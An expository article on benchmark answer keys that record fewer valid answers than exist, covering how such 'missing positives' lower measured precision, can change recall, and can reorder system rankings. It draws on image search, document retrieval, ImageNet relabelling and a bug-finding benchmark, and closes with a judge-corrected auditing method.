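# Incomplete Ground-Truth Labels in Benchmarks: How Unrecorded Valid Answers Distort Scores and What Can Be Done

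## Why benchmarks record fewer answers than are valid

A benchmark is a set of test inputs and the answers that its builders accept as correct. A system's score depends on how often its outputs agree with those answers. For many tasks, an input has more correct answers than anyone wrote down. A well-known case is MS-COCO, a collection of about 123,000 photographs of everyday scenes with five captions each. One of its captions reads "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet". *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows this caption beside photographs of two tennis players. The caption fits both photographs, but MS-COCO pairs it with only one.

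This matters when researchers use the collection to test image search. They give a system the caption, and the system has to find the matching photograph among thousands. If it returns the photograph of the other tennis player, it scores zero, just as it would for an unrelated photograph.

### The basic terms

Matching captions to photographs is a *one-to-many task*, meaning that one input has several valid outputs. Chun and Russakovsky (2025) call this property "multiplicity" and define it formally in *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*. Let R be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a valid match for x. Multiplicity exists if R pairs at least one x with more than one y.

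The photograph that MS-COCO lists for the tennis caption is the caption's *recorded answer*. Any other photograph that the caption fits is a *missing positive*, a valid output that the benchmark does not record and so counts as wrong. Missing positives make a system's score differ from the score it would get if the benchmark recorded every valid answer. For example, suppose that eight photographs in the collection fit the tennis caption, including the recorded one. A search system returns five photographs, of which four fit the caption but none is the recorded answer.

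| Term | Definition | Tennis example |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | valid outputs returned ÷ all outputs returned | 4/5 = 80% |
| Measured precision | recorded answers returned ÷ all outputs returned | 0/5 = 0% |
| True recall | valid outputs returned ÷ all valid outputs | 4/8 = 50% |
| Measured recall | recorded answers returned ÷ all recorded answers | 0/1 = 0% |
| Coverage | valid recorded answers ÷ all valid outputs | 1/8 = 12.5% |
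| Label precision | valid recorded answers ÷ all recorded answers | 1/1 = 100% |

Coverage and label precision describe the benchmark, so they stay the same whichever system takes the test.

Image-search papers usually report *Recall@k*, the share of recorded answers that appear in a system's top k results. With one recorded answer per caption, this is how often that answer appears in the top k. For the tennis caption above, Recall@5 is zero, although four of the five results are good.

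The invented coverage figure of 12.5% is close to the real one. Chun and colleagues found that MS-COCO records 13.8% of the valid photographs for a caption and 21.1% of the valid captions for a photograph, counting a pair as valid if human checkers accepted it. Actual coverage is probably lower, since the checkers saw only candidates that one of five retrieval models had retrieved.

### The closed-world assumption

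Chun and Russakovsky point out that a single caption can be a perfectly good sample from the set of acceptable ones. A short list of answers does harm only when the scoring rule treats it as the whole set. This rule, called the *closed-world assumption*, counts any answer the benchmark does not record as wrong. The name comes from database theory, where a fact missing from the database counts as false. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the same rule as common practice in document search, where each query has one or a few relevant passages on record and evaluators assume the rest of the collection is irrelevant.

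The assumption can reverse a grade. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters react to glucose and not to other sugars. A search system fetched a document explaining that the meter relies on glucose oxidase, an enzyme very specific to glucose. The benchmark lists that document as irrelevant, although it contains the same passage, word for word, as the document the benchmark records. If an evaluator concludes from these labels that the search failed, a language model that declines to answer earns credit for caution, while one that reads the passage and answers correctly loses points.

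### How the gaps arise

The recorded pairs in MS-COCO are a by-product of how the builders collected the captions. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) reports that workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote five captions for every photograph. Each caption was paired only with the photograph its writer was looking at, and nobody compared it with other photographs. For part of the test set, the builders collected forty captions per photograph, because automatic scores for caption-writing programs agree better with human judgement when there are more reference captions. The extra captions help to grade a new caption for a given photograph, but they don't help with image search, because each one adds one recorded pair and thousands of unchecked ones.

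Many of those unchecked pairs are probably valid. Chun and Russakovsky observe that a camera records everything in front of it, whereas a caption writer mentions only a few things, so the same caption can fit many other scenes. MS-COCO is also built around 80 kinds of common object, so it probably contains photographs that closely resemble each other.

In other benchmarks, valid answers go unrecorded because annotators stop once they have a good answer. MS MARCO is a collection built from questions typed into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) explain in *MS MARCO* that Bing fetched web pages for each question, software extracted about ten passages from them, and a human editor wrote an answer and marked the passages used to write it. Editors did not have to mark every passage containing the answer, and Bajaj and colleagues call the labels incomplete. The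 labels were sufficient for the original purpose, testing reading comprehension, but they later became the answer key for a search benchmark over all 8.8 million passages. A valid passage can be missing from that key because the editor saw it and did not need it, or because it was never among the ten.

According to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021), 94% of the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set have exactly one recorded passage, and none has more than four. The editors also do not seem to have been encouraged to choose the best passage, according to the same paper, so the recorded one may be mediocre.

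Some answer keys record what people happened to do, without any annotator searching for valid answers. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests bug-finding programs against 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed within 18 months. A real bug that nobody fixed in that time is missing from the list, so reporting it lowers a program's precision score. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Paina and colleagues suspect that maintainers tend to fix bugs with visible effects, while programs are better at spotting subtle logic errors.

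### Why nobody labels everything

Annotators can't find every missing answer by checking all possible query-passage pairs, because there are too many. MS MARCO has roughly 1 million queries and 8.8 million passages, which makes about 8.8 trillion pairs, as Rassin and colleagues note. At ten seconds a pair, a full-time annotator would need about twelve years to check a single query.

A test needs far fewer than a million queries, but the development set alone still yields some 62 billion pairs. MS-COCO's much smaller test portion, with 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions, yields 125 million. The number of pairs is the product of the two sizes, so doubling both quadruples the work.

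Newer and more specialised benchmarks face the same limit. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) describes a medical search benchmark on maternal, newborn and reproductive health with 3,185 queries and 63,650 pieces of text, which make about 203 million query-text pairs. Its builders obtained labels for 230,964 of these pairs and treated the rest as irrelevant. A second round of judging showed that the first had caught only about half of the relevant pieces then known, so the unlabelled pairs may include more relevant ones.

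Document-search researchers have long relied on *pooling*, in which they collect the top results of several systems and ask assessors to judge only those. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, works this way. Even a shallow pool often takes dozens of judgements per query, as Arabzadeh and colleagues point out, so TREC collections typically have dozens of queries, while MS MARCO has thousands with one answer each. A fixed budget can cover many judgements per query or many queries, but neither option comes close to recording every valid answer.

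Pooling leaves some relevant documents unjudged, and a system that finds them scores lower than it should. Both Rassin and colleagues and Kochergin and Konovalov trace this concern to work by Justin Zobel in 1998 and by Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees in 2004. The gaps persist. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports 29,824 relevant passages missing from established search benchmarks that had recorded 6,976, or about 19% of the relevant passages now known.

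### Missing positives, wrong labels and disagreement

Missing positives are easy to confuse with wrong labels and with real disagreement among annotators, but each problem needs a different fix.

A wrong label is a recorded answer that is not valid. For example, MS-COCO pairs the caption "A group of birds flying above the beach" with a photograph of kites. A few of its captions are not descriptions at all, such as "I am unable to see an image above", presumably from workers whose picture had failed to load. Such entries need correcting or deleting, but they are rare. Chun and colleagues estimate that about 96% of MS-COCO's recorded answers are valid, but that these include only 14% to 21% of all valid answers. Missing answers are therefore the larger problem, and correcting the wrong labels would not add them.

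Disagreement is real when careful people reasonably reach different conclusions about the same item. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of someone who is asked "Everything ok?" and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", which could mean yes or no. Asking more annotators would show how opinion divides, but it would not settle which answer is correct.

A model of the labelling process helps to show why missing positives are different. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the case in which each item has one true label. They write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

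Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the true label, and the other terms are sources of error. β<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of the item, as with the ambiguous sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". ρ<sub>i</sub> is the effect of the annotator's lasting habits and expertise, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> is the effect of temporary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. The model applies only to items that somebody looked at, and a missing positive usually has no Y at all. No annotator considered the tennis caption next to the second player, so the pair was counted as a "no" under the closed-world assumption. Inter-annotator agreement statistics therefore cannot reveal such pairs.

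Even where annotators did look, separating mistakes from reasonable differences takes some effort. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs were deliberately drawn from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators explained each label in a sentence, and at least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By that test, 188 of the 500 items contained errors, but an average of 1.5 labels per item remained after errors were removed. Some cases are still unclear under this procedure. One annotator thought that a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted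 a price of up to $5 and later withdrew the label, although two colleagues found the reasoning acceptable.

The boundary between disagreement and missing positives is also unclear. Plank uses "human label variation" for all plausible differences between labels, including cases where several answers are correct. A workable test is to show an unrecorded pair to several people. If nearly all accept it, it is a missing positive, and if they split, it is a case of disagreement. How many pairs pass depends on how strict the question is, so any count of missing positives involves a decision, stated or not, about what counts as valid. Chun and colleagues let their workers answer "Partially YES", for instance when a caption mentions one gray horse and the photograph shows a gray horse and a white one. Partial and full acceptances each made up roughly a third of the answers or slightly more.

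### Two meanings of "false negative"

Much of the literature calls a missing positive a "false negative", but the phrase is ambiguous. Rassin and colleagues use it for a labeling error in which the benchmark treats a relevant passage as irrelevant. More commonly, it means a system's failure to find or accept something it should have. Paina and colleagues use it in this sense when they describe the filter that compares reported bugs with recorded ones, whose thresholds they set to avoid discarding true matches.

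Both senses can apply to a single search result. When a system returns the photograph of the second tennis player, that photograph is a false negative in the labels, and the scoring program counts it as a false positive for the system. Below, *missing positive* means a valid answer that the labels omit, and *missed answer* means a valid answer that a system fails to return.

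## What missing answers do to precision, recall and system rankings

Valid answers missing from a benchmark's labels lower a system's measured precision. They leave its measured recall unchanged on average if the recorded answers are a random sample of the valid ones. They can also cause the benchmark to rank two systems in the wrong order if it records more of one system's valid outputs than of the other's.

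### Precision falls, but recall can stay the same

Suppose that an input has *n* valid outputs and that the benchmark records a fraction *c* of them, its coverage. A system returns *k* outputs, *h* of them valid, and the benchmark records a fraction *s* of those *h*. If every recorded answer is valid, the system has returned *sh* of the *cn* recorded answers, so

measured precision = *sh* / *k* = *s* × true precision

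measured recall = *sh* / *cn* = (*s* / *c*) × true recall

Both equations hold exactly for any one input. The unknown in them is *s*, the *recorded share* of the system's valid outputs. If a valid answer is equally likely to be recorded whether or not the system returns it, *s* equals *c* on average. Expected measured precision is then *c* times true precision, and expected measured recall equals true recall.

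Take an input with 10 valid answers, of which the benchmark records 2, and a system that returns 5 outputs, all valid. True precision is 1.0 and true recall is 0.5. On average, one of the two recorded answers is among the five outputs, so precision falls to 0.2 and recall stays at 0.5. On a single input the result depends on luck:

| Recorded answers among the five outputs | Probability | Measured precision | Measured recall |
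|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A single input therefore gives a poor estimate of recall, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of inputs. Measured precision remains too low however many inputs are averaged, because missing answers can only lower it.

The precision equation can also be used to estimate true precision from incomplete labels. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022) discusses tasks such as tagging Wikipedia articles with any of about 500,000 categories, where nobody checked every category for every article. If evaluators divide each recorded hit by the probability that it would be recorded, their estimate of precision will be right on average. That probability is hard to know, and Schultheis and colleagues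 show that a widely used formula for it can produce precision scores above 300%.

Much of the work on this problem assumes that valid answers are recorded at random. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, which reduces the problem to estimating the share of unlabelled examples that are positive. In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) use that share to correct biased scores.

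Even when labels are recorded at random, evaluators can underestimate recall by scoring inputs that have no recorded answer as zero. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) gives an example with two valid labels, of which the system predicts one. Each label has a one-in-three chance of being recorded. True recall is 0.5, but measured recall averages only 0.28, because in four cases out of nine neither label is recorded and the score is zero. If evaluators leave those cases out, the average is exactly 0.5.

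The system must also rank the recorded answers against the whole collection. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) examines recommender systems tested on users' ratings of randomly selected items. Under the usual procedure, Recall@5 on such data correlates only weakly with Recall@50 over the full catalogue. The paper's method gives an unbiased estimate of recall over the full catalogue by also using the system's predictions for all unrated items.

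### What "missing labels depress recall" means

Recall can still look very low on a one-to-many task. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, gives each photograph one label from a list of 1,000 classes. One photograph is labelled "computer mouse". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the test photographs and found eight valid classes in this one, including a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. If the original label had been chosen at random from the eight, a perfect classifier with one guess would match it 12.5% of the time.

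In general, suppose that a benchmark records one of *m* valid answers at random. A perfect system puts valid answers first, so its top *k* results contain min(*k*, *m*) of them, and its expected Recall@k is min(*k*, *m*) / *m*. No system can do better on average unless it can predict which answer the benchmark records. For *m* = 8:

| Results returned (k) | Expected Recall@k, one answer on record | Recall@k, all eight on record | Chance that the top k contains a valid answer |
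|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recording the other seven answers would not raise recall, because a single result can contain only one of the eight. The missing labels instead lower the measured *hit rate*, the share of inputs for which the top *k* contains at least one valid answer. With one recorded answer per input, Recall@k and the measured hit rate are the same number. A Recall@1 of 12.5% can therefore be misread as a failure on seven out of eight inputs, even though the system answered all of them correctly.

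So missing labels depress recall in only three cases: when "recall" means the hit rate, when evaluators score inputs without a recorded answer as zero, or when the system finds recorded answers less often than unrecorded ones (*s* < *c*).

*Completing Missing Annotation* rescored 25 search systems after adding missing valid passages to the labels of seven search collections. The hit rate in the top ten rose for every system. It rose from 0.42 to 0.65 for BM25, a classic method that matches words, and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Arctic, a newer system that compares numerical representations of texts. Arctic gained less even though valid passages missing from the original labels made up 20.8% of its top ten results, against 14.6% for BM25. This is probably because Arctic already had a recorded hit for most queries, and finding more valid passages for those queries doesn't raise the hit rate. The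 new labels do raise Arctic's precision more than BM25's.

The 12.5% ceiling also assumes that the recorded label is picked at random from the valid ones. According to Volkov and colleagues, the original ImageNet label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph, and often does not name the most prominent object. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn these patterns and beat the ceiling by guessing which valid label was recorded.

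### When recall comes out too high

Measured recall exceeds true recall whenever *s* is greater than *c*, which happens if the recorded answers are the easy ones. Suppose an input has 10 valid answers and the annotators recorded the 5 most conspicuous. A system that finds those 5 and only one of the others has a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 60%. The same effect occurs in photographs with many small objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) added objects that the original annotators of MS-COCO had not marked, and the scores of object detectors fell, mainly because of lower recall.

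Pooling has a similar effect. If assessors judge everything that a group of systems returns, they record all the valid outputs of those systems, so *s* is 1. Precision is correct for those systems, but their measured recall is 1/*c* times true recall, because the count of valid documents leaves out those that none of the systems found.

### When two systems change places

Because measured precision is *s* times true precision, a better system can score below a worse one.

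| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Recorded share of valid outputs (s) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Measured precision | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Suppose systems A and B each return 100 outputs. A returns 90 valid ones, of which 27 are on record, and B returns 60, of which 30 are on record. B then scores higher on measured precision (0.30 to 0.27) even though A's true precision is higher (0.9 to 0.6). The order reverses exactly when the ratio of B's recorded share, meaning the fraction of its valid outputs that are on record, to A's (here 0.5/0.3, or 1.67) is greater than the ratio of A's true precision to B's (0.9/0.6, or 1.5). The order on recall reverses too, because both systems return the same number of outputs and the benchmark divides their recorded hits by the same total.

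Low coverage alone cannot reverse the expected ranking. If the benchmark recorded 3% of each system's valid outputs, A would score 0.027 and B 0.018, so A would still be ahead. With scores this low, though, it would take many inputs to tell the systems apart.

In practice, the share of valid answers that the labels record often differs between systems. Recommender systems are a clear case, because their labels cover only items that users have already come across, often through an earlier recommender. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) points out that if a new system reliably finds things the user would enjoy but has never heard of, the test either ignores them or counts them as irrelevant. A system that repeats familiar suggestions has a larger share of its valid answers recorded.

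Kochergin and Konovalov looked at cases in which a search system had fetched none of the recorded documents, and asked how often the fetched text really lacked the information needed. This share was lower for better search systems, so missing labels were a less reliable sign of failure for them.

That result relies on large language models as judges, and lenient judges might accept any text on the right topic. To test for this, Kochergin and Konovalov also showed the judges texts fetched for other conversations. Qwen3-14B accepted none of 858 such texts, phi-4 accepted 4.1%, and smaller models accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%. In some cases no judge was necessary, because the fetched text contained a nearly word-for-word copy of a recorded document. The judges agreed on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

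### D-MERIT: keeping one label out of many

To measure how often missing labels reverse rankings, researchers need a benchmark with very few missing labels, so that they can remove some and compare the rankings. Rassin and colleagues built one, called D-MERIT, from Wikipedia's "list of" pages. Each query describes a group, such as "names of National Wildlife Refuges in West Virginia". A passage is relevant if it shows that something belongs to the group. For every member of a list, Rassin and colleagues collected the articles that link to it, and the language model GPT-4 judged whether each article's introduction was relevant.

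GPT-4 judged about 250,000 passages for roughly 2,500 queries. Rassin and colleagues dropped queries with fewer than five relevant passages, which left 1,196 queries and 60,333 relevant passages in a collection of about 6.5 million. The remaining queries have a mean of 50 relevant passages and a median of 22.

The labels are nearly complete, but they contain errors. Rassin and colleagues pooled the top 20 results of 12 search systems for 23 of the queries. Human raters found only 35 relevant passages missing from D-MERIT, which already contained 990 for these queries. The pool held 346 of these 1,025 passages. If it had been the only source of labels, the measured recall of the 12 systems on these queries would have been about three times too high. In a separate check, a human rater disagreed with 141 (22%) of 650 "relevant" labels from GPT-4, even though the rater could see those labels.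 The "true" ranking in the experiments is therefore the ranking based on GPT-4's labels.

The experiments used the same 12 systems. Five match words, four compare numerical representations of texts, and three combine the two methods. With all labels in place, their Recall@20 ranged from 9.6% to 24.1%. Rassin and colleagues then kept one relevant passage per query, ranked the systems again and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

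τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ) / 2. With 12 systems there are 66 pairs.

| Which relevant passage they kept | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A random one (average of 1,000 trials) | 0.936 | 3.2% |
| The one from the most-linked article | 0.696 | 15.1% |
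| The shortest | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| The longest | 0.545 | 22.8% |
| The first one that a given search system finds (average over the 12 systems) | 0.616 | 19.2% |

Random labels gave almost the right ranking, although they covered only 2% of the relevant passages. The recall equation predicts this, because random recording leaves recall correct on average and averaging over 1,196 queries removes most of the noise. The ranking was somewhat less stable with Recall@5 (τ = 0.815).

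Random labels are hard to get, however, because an annotator would have to read randomly chosen passages until a relevant one came up. Rassin and colleagues estimate that this would take about 16,000 judgements per query in MS MARCO. In practice, annotators start from the results of a search system, and the last row of the table shows this case. Rassin and colleagues used each system in turn to supply the labels and left that system out of the resulting ranking.

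The rankings depended heavily on which system supplied the labels. QLD, a word-matching method, ranked ninth of 12 systems with all labels present. With labels from BM25, another word-matching method, QLD came first among the remaining systems. With labels from any of four systems that rely wholly or partly on numerical representations of text, it came last. Systems that work alike tend to find the same passages, so labels from one raise the share of the other's passages that are labeled.

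Rassin and colleagues conclude that large differences between systems usually survive. For pairs whose difference was highly significant with all labels present (p < 0.01), a single label chosen by a search system gave the right order in 82.9% of cases. An error rate of 17.1% is high for comparisons that look settled. These differences also need not be large, because with 1,196 queries even a modest difference can be highly significant. A third of pairs with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 came out in the wrong order, as did half of the pairs without a significant difference, which is no better than chance. The one-third figure rises to 79% with Recall@5, so it may be based on only a few pairs.

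Rassin and colleagues also added the missing labels back step by step, starting from the labels that search systems had chosen. For pairs of systems with a highly significant difference, labeling about 20% of the relevant passages was enough to reach a τ of 0.8, which means that one pair in ten was in the wrong order. For pairs without a significant difference, nearly all the relevant passages were needed. Many benchmarks with one recorded answer per query have coverage well below 20%.

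These figures may not carry over to other benchmarks. D-MERIT's queries ask for every member of a group, and most have dozens of relevant passages, whereas an ordinary question may have only a few. Rassin and colleagues expect most of their conclusions to generalise, but say they could demonstrate them only on their own dataset.

### Image recognition: scores move more than ranks

Relabelling has changed scores in image recognition considerably, but rankings much less. An early debate was about how to compare two test sets, the original and ImageNetV2 from 2019. ImageNetV2's builders collected new photographs by the same procedure as the original. Classifiers did 11 to 14 percentage points worse on the new set, which many researchers took as a sign that the classifiers generalise badly.

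Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, suspected that missing labels contributed to classifiers' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. They tested 315 classifiers on both sets. With one recorded label per image, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and it was below one point for 78 classifiers. They also used a measure that takes as many guesses per image as the image has valid labels, and gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels. The drop on this measure was 0 to 6 points, which is hard to compare directly with the drops in accuracy.

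Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely a product of the scoring rule. They may well be right that the rule exaggerates the drop, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Their labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects, which found several valid labels for 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones. If annotators in the second project accepted labels more readily, a guess on a new image had more chances to count as correct, which alone would shrink the drop. In an earlier sample, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, the shares were 30.0% and 34.4%. Volkov and colleagues have since found several labels on 33.3% of the original images, about twice the share that Anzaku and colleagues used. Some of the drop also remained when Anzaku and colleagues compared images with the same number of labels.

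The study also reports large changes in rank, with one classifier moving from 81st place to 10th. The new ranking is based on artificial images, each made by pasting two to nine cut-out objects onto a black background. It measures how many of those objects a classifier can name, which is a different skill from naming one object in a photograph. The changes therefore do not show that missing labels alter the ImageNet ranking.

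Better evidence on rankings comes from tests that keep the photographs and change only the labels. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the original and the new labels for ImageNet's test photographs. Three language models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points, while models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. Still, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order (τ = 0.82), and the models in each of those pairs had been within 1.7 points of each other on the original labels. The new labels also corrected the roughly 12% of images whose original label was wrong, so missing positives are not the only cause of these changes.

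An earlier test by the same group shows how the recorded share produces such swaps. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes and scored 13 models. They also report how often each model was correct under both sets of labels, which makes it possible to calculate *s*, the share of a model's valid answers that match the original label:

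| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Recorded share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet) | 90.1% | 90.0% | 94% |
| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet) | 85.3% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (trained on images with text) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o (language model that accepts images) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 88% |
| PaliGemma 2 (language model that accepts images) | 37.1% | 47.9% | 75% |

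SigLIP 2 leads EfficientNetV2 by less than one point on the new labels, and a difference of about one point in their recorded shares was enough to hide that lead on the original labels. GPT-4o has a much lower recorded share than EVA-02, which widened the gap between them from 7.7 points on the new labels to 13.7 on the original ones, but EVA-02 is ahead on both. Across all 13 models, only places three to seven differ between the two rankings.

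The calculated shares are slightly too low. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that contain none of the 1,000 classes, which also increases the gains of models that rarely match the original label.

Even very poor labels can leave a ranking almost unchanged. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that an earlier model failed to classify however they were cropped. Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label. Scoring models against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by 1.0 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Nearly every good model is marked wrong on a mislabeled image, so these images lower the models' scores but do little to change their order.

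### What separates the cases

D-MERIT and the image tests differ most in coverage. If a benchmark records nearly all valid answers, the recorded shares of two good systems cannot be far apart. Suppose an input has 100 valid answers, the benchmark records 70 of them, and two systems each find 80. Between 50 and 70 of each system's 80 must be recorded, so *s* lies between 62.5% and 87.5% for both. A system whose true precision is more than 1.4 times the other's will therefore always score higher. If the benchmark records only 2 of the 100 answers, a system that finds 20 may have both of them or neither, so no lead in true precision guarantees a higher score.

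This fits the results for object detection. The re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues increased the number of marked objects in MS-COCO by 40%, so the original labels had covered roughly 70% of the objects now marked. All six detectors scored lower on the new labels, but only two pairs of adjacent detectors swapped places in the ranking. In D-MERIT's single-label tests, by contrast, coverage was 2%.

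How annotators found the answers matters as much as coverage. Random labels in D-MERIT had the same 2% coverage but gave nearly the right ranking, so coverage alone does not explain the results. Labels drawn from one system's results favour similar systems, and labels limited to what is easy to see favour systems that find only that. Training on the benchmark's own labels can bias the ranking further. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first on the new labels, ahead of detectors trained on the old ones.

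Missing labels can most easily reverse the ranking of systems with close scores, and many comparisons in current research are between such systems. *Completing Missing Annotation* found that 20 of its 25 search systems changed rank, and Chun and colleagues also saw image-search models change places when they added missing captions and photographs. But a count of changed ranks can exaggerate the effect. Ten of the 25 search systems combine one of two basic methods with one of five programs that reorder its results, and several of these had nearly the same share of missing positives in their top ten. Systems that similar can swap places after a very small change in score. Kendall's τ, together with the size of the score gaps that closed, better shows whether the original ranking was misleading.

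## Estimating how many valid answers are missing

To correct a precision score, an evaluator needs to know how many of the system's unrecorded outputs are valid. The evaluator can estimate this by auditing a few hundred outputs. Correcting a recall score is harder, because recall depends on the total number of valid answers, including those that nobody has found.

### Auditing the outputs that match nothing

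Call an output *unmatched* if it matches no recorded answer. An audit of unmatched outputs has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the system's unmatched outputs.
2. Mix in items already known to be valid or invalid. The invalid ones should be near misses, because almost any judge will reject an absurd answer.
3. Ask judges to mark every item as valid or invalid, without telling them which system produced it or whether it matched a recorded answer.
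4. Measure the judges' error rates on the known items and correct the result for them.
5. Report the corrected figure with an interval.

The correction in step 4 is the one epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that judges accept a share *Se* of valid items (their *sensitivity*) and reject a share *Sp* of invalid ones (their *specificity*). If a share *v* of the sampled outputs is valid, the share that the judges accept will be

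*q* = *v* × *Se* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *Sp*)

The first term is the valid outputs that they rightly accept, and the second is the invalid ones that they let through. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Corrected precision then adds up the valid outputs in both groups. If *m* is the measured precision, and *v*<sub>m</sub> and *v*<sub>u</sub> are the valid shares of matched and unmatched outputs,

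corrected precision = *m* × *v*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *m*) × *v*<sub>u</sub>

The matched outputs need checking too, since some recorded answers are wrong.

Suppose a system has a measured precision of 10%, and all the outputs that match recorded answers are valid. Judges accept half of a sample of its unmatched outputs. They also accept 95% of known valid items and reject 80% of known invalid ones. The valid share of unmatched outputs is then (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.8 − 1) = 40%, and corrected precision is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%.

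The interval has to allow for the uncertainty in the judges' error rates as well as in the sample. With *n* sampled outputs, *n*<sub>1</sub> known valid items and *n*<sub>0</sub> known invalid ones, the standard error of *v* is approximately

√[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *v*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *v*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*<sub>0</sub> ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With 200 sampled outputs and 100 known items of each kind, the 95% interval for the example runs from 29% to 51%, and corrected precision lies between 36% and 56%. Poor judges widen the interval because the denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, approaches zero as their verdicts get closer to random guessing. Eventually the interval is too wide to use.

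Known invalid items matter most when judges tend to say yes. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) studied entity linking, the task of connecting names in a text to the right Wikipedia pages. They showed crowd workers existing links, which the workers could accept, change or remove. The links came from two linking programs and from the benchmarks' own labels. Workers accepted nearly all of the programs' links, often at a higher rate than the benchmarks' own. Depending on the benchmark, between 10% and 70% of the accepted links were missing from its labels. In the ACE2004 benchmark, workers accepted 96.4% of the recorded links, but nearly 65% of all accepted links were missing from the labels, so the labels had high precision but low coverage.

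Ding and colleagues point out that people tend to accept whatever they are shown. They gave every worker three control links and discarded the work of anyone who failed on them. This removes careless workers, but three links per person give little evidence of how often the remaining workers accept a wrong link. If workers accepted every right link and half of the wrong ones, a 95% acceptance rate would mean that 90% of the links were valid. That correction would be small, but it grows as the true share of valid links falls.

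### PROBE: low precision, mostly real bugs

The largest gap between measured and corrected precision comes from PROBE, the benchmark of 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed in 20 software projects. Paina and colleagues tested ten language models as coding agents, which can read files and run commands on their own. The agents reported very few bugs when asked to check a whole project at once, so Paina and colleagues split the projects into 740 small batches of files and ran a separate session on each. Across all 20 projects, no agent had a measured precision above 8.1% or a recall above 20.8%.

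To find out whether the other 92% or more of the reports were false alarms, Paina and colleagues sampled 100 findings from each of nine models. Two language models judged each finding, and each had to produce a demonstration of the bug on realistic input. If they disagreed, two other models judged it, and if those disagreed too, the verdict was inconclusive. The whole panel cost $772, or 86 cents per finding. Leaving out inconclusive verdicts, it confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a recorded bug and 84% of those that did not. At a measured precision of 7%, roughly the average, that gives

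0.07 × 0.96 + 0.93 × 0.84 = 85%

So about 85% of the reports describe real bugs, and only about 8% of those bugs are on record. The share of reports that describe real bugs ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4, even though the two models' measured precision was almost the same (5.8% and 6.9%).

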